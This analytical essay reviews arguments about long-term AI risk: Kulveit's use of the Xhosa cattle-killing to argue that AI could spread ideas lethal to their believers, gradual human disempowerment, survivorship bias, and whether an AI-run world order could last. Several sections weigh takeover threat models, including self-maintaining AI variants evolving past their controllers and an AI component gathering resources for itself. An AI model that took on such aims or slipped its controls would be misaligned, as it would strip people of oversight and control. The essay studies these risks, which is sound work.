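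About 15% of the Xhosa refused to kill their cattle, a rough figure that Peires (1986) infers partly from how many men still lived in the worst-hit areas at the end of 1857. His paper, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, finds that neither disease, politics, religion, family, age nor sex explains the split. The unbelievers' leaders were mostly wealthy men who had begun to sell the meat and grain that custom expected them to share. They weren't generally more sceptical, since many of them trusted diviners and feared witches. Chief Anta's people also refused, probably because lungsickness never reached their home high in the mountains.

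Wealth, location or ties to the colony therefore protected people at least as much as good judgement did. Children who had made none of the decisions starved, while some unbelievers ended the period well off and bought ploughs and wagons. The colony gained land and workers, with more than 29,000 Xhosa registered for labour there by the end of 1857.

### Ideas that no longer need living people

In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues from this history that ideas have always needed living people to remember them and pass them on. No popular cake recipe is millions of words long or kills the cook. An ideology can be very bad for its followers and still spread, but if it kills them all, it disappears too. Kulveit thinks this has limited how harmful a culture can be to its people and still survive, and that the cattle-killing prophecy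 went past that limit.

He compares the floor to a limit on disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to spread, but this limit doesn't protect a species that only occasionally catches the virus from another species in which it circulates. Suppose everyone who holds a certain idea passes it on to two people a year. If the idea kills its holders within three months, each passes it on to only half a person on average, and it dies out. But if AI systems pass the same idea to 1,000 new people every day, it keeps spreading however quickly those people die.

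Kulveit gives a harmless example of ideas passing through AI. In May 2024, Google's AI recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended glue. People still did part of the copying, so the case shows that AI can revive a bad idea but not that it can sustain one without human help.

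Kulveit worries most about ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas through AI, and doesn't think mass suicide is the most likely danger. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs, or that a machine that keeps them blissful is better than real life. Votes and wealth would not protect people whose preferences had changed in this way. As he puts it, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

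Many believers in the prophecy survived and gave it up because it had failed, so his account, in which the belief died with the community it destroyed, is too simple. Boudry describes this kind of correction in a commentary on shamanism, arguing that nobody could keep up faith in a ritual for stopping the seasons because it would always fail. People could still notice that an idea had failed even if AI systems had spread it.

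However, people don't abandon every mistaken belief when it disappoints them. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, ask why so many methods of divination persist although they are useless for finding things out. Before Nongqawuse, two other Xhosa prophets, Nxele and Mlanjeni, had also ordered people to kill certain cattle, and their failures did not discredit her. The wider hope behind the cattle-killing also survived, and Peires finds that prophecies of a coming redeemer remained powerful well into the twentieth century.

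### Objections to Kulveit's argument

One reader of the essay replied that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group, so they are a strange example in an argument about human extinction. This doesn't refute Kulveit, who claims that the prophecy died out, not the people. The Xhosa's recovery owed a great deal to people who had not made the mistake. Some Xhosa had kept their cattle, and starving people could find food and work in places that had not joined the movement. Today's nine million also include many descendants of the Mfengu, neighbours of the Xhosa who almost all refused to slaughter their cattle.

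The same reader objected that Kulveit's argument would also imply that most of the world's ideas should evolve to be as deadly to the Xhosa as possible, since those ideas don't need Xhosa people to carry them. Another reader answered that selection wouldn't favour deadliness to the Xhosa, because killing them wouldn't help an idea to spread. That is right, and it limits what Kulveit has shown. If harm to humans has no effect on how often AI systems copy an idea, selection will neither prevent the harm nor promote it. Selection would favour harmful ideas only where the harm helped them to spread, as when money or attention taken from people is used to spread the idea to others.

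The comparison with the Xhosa also leaves out that AI systems don't share the human need for food, water and safety. Other peoples have the same needs as the Xhosa, so an idea that helps people flourish in Brazil is unlikely to be fatal in the Eastern Cape. Even so, people have sometimes done great harm with ideas whose success didn't depend on the victims. The settlers' belief in their right to Xhosa land, for example, spread among settlers regardless of what it did to the Xhosa.

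Another reader compared AI with social media, where platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them stay sane and capable. The results have been bad in some ways but haven't threatened humanity's existence. This reader guessed that the danger Kulveit describes has about a 10% chance of proving existential, provided people have loyal AI advisers as capable as humans. Social media is a weak test, though, because platforms still need living people to read their posts.

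Another reply is that selection against deadly ideas may never have been very reliable. People in China used toxic elixirs of immortality for centuries, and handwashing became widespread only recently. When harm takes years to appear, people may pass on a deadly idea many times before it kills them. If so, AI would weaken a protection that never worked well against slow harm. The loss would matter most for ideas that kill quickly, which are also the ones people recognise soonest.

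### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit's argument about culture extends *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he co-wrote. The paper argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI makes no sudden leap and no AI system sets out to seize power. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because these institutions needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to hold them. As AI takes over these roles, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less, and people lose much of their influence over it.

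Many past corrections depended on people being able to withhold something. Workers went on strike, taxpayers refused to pay, soldiers deserted and talented people emigrated. A government that runs on AI labour and AI police would lose little if its citizens did any of these things. The pressure from discontented groups that Peter Railton describes would then weaken for all of them at once.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part of this process. More capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces people from jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. People aren't guaranteed a living wage even if, as some economists would argue, they will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where AI's lead over them is smallest. If an AI system can do a day's work for $2, and employers can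 get as many such systems as they want, nobody will pay a person much more than $2 for the same work.

Critics reply that people don't depend only on wages. One of Kulveit's readers, who lives in Belgium, pointed out that Belgians without jobs would still have savings, police protection and the vote, and that a government that stopped paying welfare would lose the next election. The reader therefore thinks a real catastrophe would require a coup, a cancelled election or a violent AI takeover, all of which people worried about long before the paper appeared. Pensioners give this objection some support, since they have kept their property and a good deal of political influence even though most employers no longer need them. But pensioners live among workers who have a reason to protect them because they expect to be old one day, and AI systems would not share that reason.

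Another participant thought that voters could gradually lose control even while elections continued. They might repeatedly agree to let AI do more with less supervision, because each time they would grow richer and nothing would go wrong. No single vote would look like the mistake, and by the time voters wanted to reverse these decisions, they might no longer understand the economy well enough to run it.

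Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that people would still constrain culture as its consumers, because they would own enormous wealth, have strong instincts not to die, and prefer to deal with AI systems that are good for them. A reply in the discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* is that culture influences what people want to buy. William MacAskill, for example, has persuaded many people to give away money and change careers without superhuman persuasion, and advanced AI systems could presumably do at least as well. Consumer choice would therefore protect people from ideas they recognise as harmful, but not from ideas that change what they count as harm.

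*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could cause riots or leave firms without customers, and AI development might stall long enough for people to change course. Much would depend on whether this happened while governments still needed their citizens' cooperation.

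### Why past recoveries are weak evidence

Survivors' accounts of history overstate how often humanity recovers from its mistakes, because groups that failed to recover left fewer descendants to tell their story, and sometimes none. Europe's recovery from the Black Death is well remembered, as are Germany's and Japan's from the Second World War, but a list of such cases will leave out many failures.

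Survivors may also disagree about what went wrong, which would make it hard for them to avoid repeating the mistake. Colonial officials blamed the cattle-killing on Xhosa chiefs who supposedly wanted to start a war. When Peires wrote in 1987, most Xhosa blamed a plot by the British governor, Sir George Grey. South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement* warns that most written sources come from colonial archives or from supporters of colonialism.

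The bias is most severe for mistakes that could kill everyone. Suppose humanity has come through ten apparent worldwide dangers. If none of them could have killed everyone, survival was certain. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all ten was about 35%. An outside observer of many such planets could treat a planet's survival as evidence favoring the first case over the second by nearly three to one. The people on a surviving planet, like the observers in Bostrom's argument about evolution, would find an unbroken record of survival in either case.

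Some philosophers conclude that our own survival is no evidence about such risks, but others disagree. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a man faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Even if survival is evidence, the relevant record is short, because people have only recently had the means to ruin the whole world. Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of up to about 3.7%.

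### Mistakes that cover the whole planet

Germany and Japan rebuilt with help from the United States, whose cities were intact, and hungry Xhosa could walk to places where people still had grain. If a mistake affects the whole planet, there are no unharmed neighbours to help the victims or take their place.

Suppose ten isolated societies each have a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake. The chance that all ten make one is about one in 10 million. If they merge into one society that makes a single choice, the chance that everyone dies is 20%. Isolation makes it very likely that somebody survives, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths, since on average two of the ten societies still die out. Having more societies also doesn't protect against something that ruins all of them together, such as one persuasive idea or one faulty AI system.

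Mistakes are also harder to recognise when the whole world makes them. As one of Kulveit's readers observed, people can see when a group that adopts a belief begins to suffer, and that discourages others from adopting it. If everyone adopts the belief at once, there is nobody to compare them with.

People have nevertheless corrected some worldwide mistakes without an unaffected population to take over. Motorists began using leaded petrol in the 1920s, and almost every country adopted it. Scientists showed that the lead was poisoning people, governments banned the petrol one after another, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The correction took nearly a century. It was possible because the poison acted slowly, doctors could measure lead in blood, and countries that stopped early gave the others a comparison. A mistake that changed people's values might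 give no such warning. Kulveit expects that losing control to AI would probably feel fine, because the culture of the time would include reasons to see it as moral progress.

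## Whether any order could hold off competition for good

A mistake that nobody recognises can still end if the order that preserves it collapses. An order with the same chance p of failing every year will last n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly risk below

**ln 2/1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007,**

or about 7 in 10 million. For a billion years, the limit is 7 in 10 billion. Someone who doubts that any order could be permanent needs to find only one danger that stays above these limits.

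### Arms races between rulers and ruled

In *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an evolutionary psychologist argues that oppression could be permanent only if the oppressed got no better at resisting over tens of thousands of generations. Conflicts between predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, almost always lead to an arms race in which each side adapts to the other. People under a ruler with fixed goals would vary and reproduce, and sooner or later some of them would stumble on ways around its controls, to which the ruler couldn't adapt.

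The psychologist argues that a ruler whose values never change is brittle, but one that changes fast enough to keep up with its subjects no longer has permanent values.

The best reply is that a ruler can keep its goals and change its methods. A chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. Forethought expects a dominant institution to do this, changing its procedures whenever it notices a mistake so that the same mistake is less likely to recur. In the forum discussion, the psychologist describes how sharply the Chinese Communist Party's policies changed between Mao, Deng and Xi, and another participant answers that its underlying logic of unlimited power never changed. The example illustrates how methods can change while goals stay the same, though a century is far too short to show whether goals could last permanently.

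This reply depends on the ruler being able to learn without changing what it wants, which is one of the less certain parts of Forethought's case. But speed would favour an AI ruler. If it revised its methods once a day, it would do so more than 9,000 times in one human generation.

Selection might not favour resistance either. A rebel who fails may die or lose her children, while everyone shares the benefit if she succeeds. If punishment caused people disposed to rebel to have 2% fewer children than others, their numbers relative to everyone else would halve about every 34 generations, and the population would grow more docile, as dogs did. Selection would favour quiet evasion, such as hiding food or extra children, because the evader keeps the benefit. Evasion can weaken a government's control, but governments have survived smuggling and tax evasion for centuries.

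A ruler could also take control of reproduction. One participant suggests that it might sterilise everyone and create children in artificial wombs, or use genetic engineering to make people submissive. The psychologist asks why any ruler would bother, arguing that people will probably stop farming animals once they can grow meat more cheaply without them, and that an AI that exploited human labour would likewise replace people with machines. The danger would then be extinction instead of endless oppression. This is a good argument about a ruler that wants labour, but it doesn't apply to a ruler that wants worshippers, or to an order that most people like and have little reason to escape.

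### Decay without rivals

Robin Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that a government without rivals might decay from within. He observes that some systems improve with time while others rot. The living world keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms age and die. Programmers add features to large software systems until the parts depend on one another so much that every further change is difficult, and eventually someone replaces the system with a new one. Legal codes also become more tangled, although reformers can sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

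Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like a living world or an ageing organism. He worries that without outside competition, officials would be freer to fight among themselves, enrich themselves and suppress dissent. He leaves the question open, and also asks whether keeping such a government simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

Hanson's evidence is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but their chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age. He later added a reference to a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of a state's ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Neither firms nor states became safer with age, and an order would probably have to become safer to last a million years.

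In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a published conversation between two members of a discussion group, one member thinks that organisations without competitors decline until they are barely competent enough not to destroy themselves, and then collapse when two crises arrive together. Suppose a government faces two independent kinds of crisis, each with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and can survive either but not both at once. Its yearly risk of collapse is 1 in 10,000, so it has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years.

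A reader of the conversation doubts that governments keep working because they have rivals. The United States, for instance, does not reduce corruption to win military contests, and the reader thinks its internal politics matter far more. The member who fears decay proposes a compromise in which a world body coordinates many smaller states that go on competing in economics, culture and sport. People could still compare ways of living, provided the world body kept that competition from turning into war.

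An institution run by loyal AI systems might avoid several causes of decay. Its officials would have no private ambitions, and it could discard its old procedures and rebuild them from a stored record of its goals, much as programmers rewrite tangled software. Hanson's examples are therefore better evidence about a world government run by people than about the institution Forethought describes.

A world government that decayed would not necessarily be corrected, because its people could not leave for a better one the way customers leave a badly run firm. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson adds that a well-run world government could be worse. If a world futarchy aimed to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might stop rivals from rising while cultural drift shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction". He is more hopeful about a world of several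 governments. *Dangers of Competent Governance* predicts that competent governments with bad goals would decline faster and those with good goals would thrive, which would help humanity adapt in the long run, after a painful transition. This could happen only if some of those governments remained independent.

### Evolution inside a self-maintaining system

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that competition would return even in a world run by a single AI system. They think any AI that can maintain itself without people would eventually evolve towards its own propagation, whatever controls its designers had built in. The post *evolution is dumb and slow right*, a short version of the argument, describes evolution as a physical process that isn't confined to the code a machine computes. It is a response to engineers who regard evolution as a crude algorithm that an intelligent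 machine would have no reason to run.

The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hardware wears out, so the system has to keep making new parts.
2. The parts and the code they hold differ, and they interact with a world that nobody can predict completely.
3. Variants whose effects help them to persist or multiply become more common, even if nobody planned or measured those effects.
4. A controller has to detect, predict and correct harmful effects, but it can model only a small fraction of what all the parts do.
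5. The effects that build up are the ones the controller misses. In time they make the Earth unfit for people, because machines and the factories that make them need very different conditions from human bodies.

Ellen and Landry think a single AI system would not escape this process, because they regard it as a changing population of parts. Error correction doesn't fully answer them. It can restore a digit that has flipped by accident, but there is no stored original for checking all the effects that a worldwide network of mines, factories and computers has on its surroundings. Forethought accepts that AI systems would still vary because they worked in different settings, and that something like a computer virus might arise without anyone intending it, but it expects supervisors to notice a fault that copies itself.

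Critics reply that the argument lacks a timescale. The second law of thermodynamics also guarantees that humanity will end, but gives no reason to expect that soon. To see how much the timescale can vary, suppose one part in a billion carries a self-promoting variant and the system replaces its parts every five years. The restoration threshold from the earlier example is also the share of copies that supervisors would have to correct to stop the variant.

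| Advantage per generation | Time to reach half of all parts | Share of copies to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 years | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | 100 million years | 1 in a million |

Variants with a small advantage spread slowly, and even weak supervision can stop them. Variants with a large advantage spread quickly, but they probably also have larger effects, which would make them easier to notice. Ellen expects human extinction within hundreds of years at most, though he acknowledges he hasn't calculated the rate. In this example, a variant would need an advantage of about 23% in every generation to reach half of all parts within 500 years.

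The argument is stronger for software, which doesn't have to wait for hardware to wear out. If programs made new copies every day, a variant with a 1% advantage would take less than six years to spread. Supervisors also can't correct even one copy in a million if they don't know what to look for. So Ellen and Landry identify a real source of variation, but they haven't shown that it must defeat every control, or would do so within any particular time.

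### Bodies and cancer

A human body is also a population of parts that wear out and need replacing. Its cells vary because of errors in copying DNA, and they can compete, as in Lewontin's example of a tumour. Yet most bodies suppress this competition for decades by limiting cell division, making many damaged cells destroy themselves, and using the immune system to attack some of the others. A participant in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* offers this as a precedent for lasting control, since multicellular organisms have kept their cells in check for hundreds of millions of years.

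Cancer develops when this control fails. Over many years, one line of cells accumulates mutations that let it escape one limit after another, which can happen without an outside enemy. Cancer causes about one in six human deaths. The cells that win this competition normally die too when they kill the body they depend on. A world order could fail in a similar way if one of its parts, such as a police force or the AI system that allocates computing power, began to gather resources for itself. This would end the order without correcting its mistakes.

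The precedent is also weaker than it appears, because only lineages have lasted for hundreds of millions of years, while a human body fails within about a century. Human lineages continue because each new body starts from a single cell, without most of the damage its parents' bodies had accumulated, and because bodies that control their cells badly tend to leave fewer offspring. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* makes the related point that groups of cells hold together only because of competition from outside.

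A single world order is like a body with no others to replace it. It could rebuild itself from a stored original, much as a lineage starts fresh with each generation. But no outside competition would test whether the rebuilt version worked, so the order would have to judge that itself.

### A flaw that everyone shares

Its judgment might be faulty, and a stored original would preserve the same fault. The pleasure-maximising civilisation described earlier made this kind of mistake when it adopted a worse design because all its AI systems found the same bad argument convincing. The reader who imagined it doubts that anyone could build a reliable filter against such arguments, since the filter would also have to reason and might have the same weakness. Committing in advance to one design wouldn't be safe either. The design might be poor from the start, or the civilisation might accept a mistaken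 argument for spending its resources on an imaginary bargain with beings in other universes.

Even rare errors of this kind would matter over long periods. If a civilisation met one important new argument every century, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of misleading everyone, the civilisation would have an even chance of being misled within about 69,000 years. To have an even chance of avoiding such an error for a million years, it would have to keep the risk from each argument below about 7 in 100,000.

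Lukas Finnveden suggests having many different people and AI systems check each argument, but this helps only to the extent that the checkers reason differently. Variety among AI systems that helps an order catch its own errors also makes internal competition harder to prevent, which gives the order a reason to make its systems alike.

The civilisation could instead forbid philosophy, but the same reader points out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. So the civilisation might also have to give up much of its technological progress.

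A shared flaw threatens the founders' values more than it threatens the order's power. The misled civilisation would still have no rivals and could go on making the wrong thing indefinitely. Selection would play no part in this change in values, and nobody would be left to correct it.

### Meeting another civilisation

An order without rivals on Earth might meet a rival in space, although this could be a billion years away. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* asks what would happen if a well-governed world encountered an expanding sphere of machines from five galaxies away. A reader suggests two outcomes other than conquest. The two sides' AI systems might merge their resources and pursue a mixture of both sets of goals. Or, if defence were strong enough, each side might keep whatever it had reached first, so both orders could survive.

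Contact would improve matters only by luck, since a civilisation can expand quickly or fight well whatever its values are.

The prospect of contact makes it harder to prepare for the distant future. The stagnant order in which Forethought has most confidence might be an easy target for an expanding one, and it would end when the Earth does. To last for billions of years, an order would have to keep learning and expanding, which would make it more likely to drift.

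Expansion would also create settlements too far apart to supervise one another. Forethought suggests that each carry perfectly preserved instructions for settling any differences when they meet. If the instructions worked, distant settlements would not become rivals merely because their habits had diverged.

### Two arguments from unlimited time

Both sides of this dispute can appeal to the length of the future. One argument is that any control must eventually fail, because even a tiny yearly risk of failure adds up to near certainty. On the other side, Forethought argues that a world with a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one.

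If the yearly chances of lock-in beginning and ending both stay constant and above zero, neither lock-in nor openness is permanent, but lock-in might still be the normal condition. Suppose an open world has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of falling under a locked-in order, and such an order has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of failing. Orders would last a million years on average, with open periods of about 1,000 years between them. In the long run, the world would be locked in 99.9% of the time, and almost everyone would live under such an order.

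The result is different if an order can keep reducing its risk. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, agree that a fixed risk makes eventual death certain. But they show that something that copies itself to different places has a chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time and the copies face independent risks.

The number of copies can therefore grow very slowly. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed each year, and survivors replace all losses at the end of the year. An institution that starts with two copies, and adds two more each time its age increases tenfold, has about a 90% chance of never losing them all. It would have 14 copies after a million years and 26 after a trillion.

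The risk has to fall fast enough, however. In the following table, t is the order's age in years:

| Risk in year t | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1% divided by t | 93% | 87% | Zero |
| 1% divided by t² | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the second case, the yearly risk keeps falling, but failure is still certain eventually because the yearly risks add up without limit. The chance of failure would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%, far longer than the stars will shine. In the third case, the yearly risks add up to less than 2%, so the order will probably never fail. "Forever" is an idealisation, since Forethought expects usable resources to run out eventually.

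As with stored data, copies don't protect an order against an event that destroys them all together. If a hostile civilisation or a shared flaw had a 1-in-a-billion chance of doing so each year, the order would have only an even chance of lasting about 690 million years, however many copies it had. *Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely, being many and being smart. Natural selection relies on numbers, whereas a single civilisation has to rely on intelligence, which might let it foresee and prevent shared dangers. But the paper finds problems with this strategy if the survivor can modify itself. An order may need to keep learning to reduce its risk, and what it learns may change what it is trying to preserve.

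Nobody knows whether the risk could keep falling in practice. If it could, the second argument would be the stronger one, because the world might get many attempts. If each new order had a 1% chance of never failing, there would be about a 50% chance of getting a lasting order within 69 attempts, unless extinction came first. People could avoid a lasting order by pushing the chance of one towards zero and keeping it there. But Forethought points out that a world that had made lasting orders permanently unlikely would probably already have stabilised itself to some degree.
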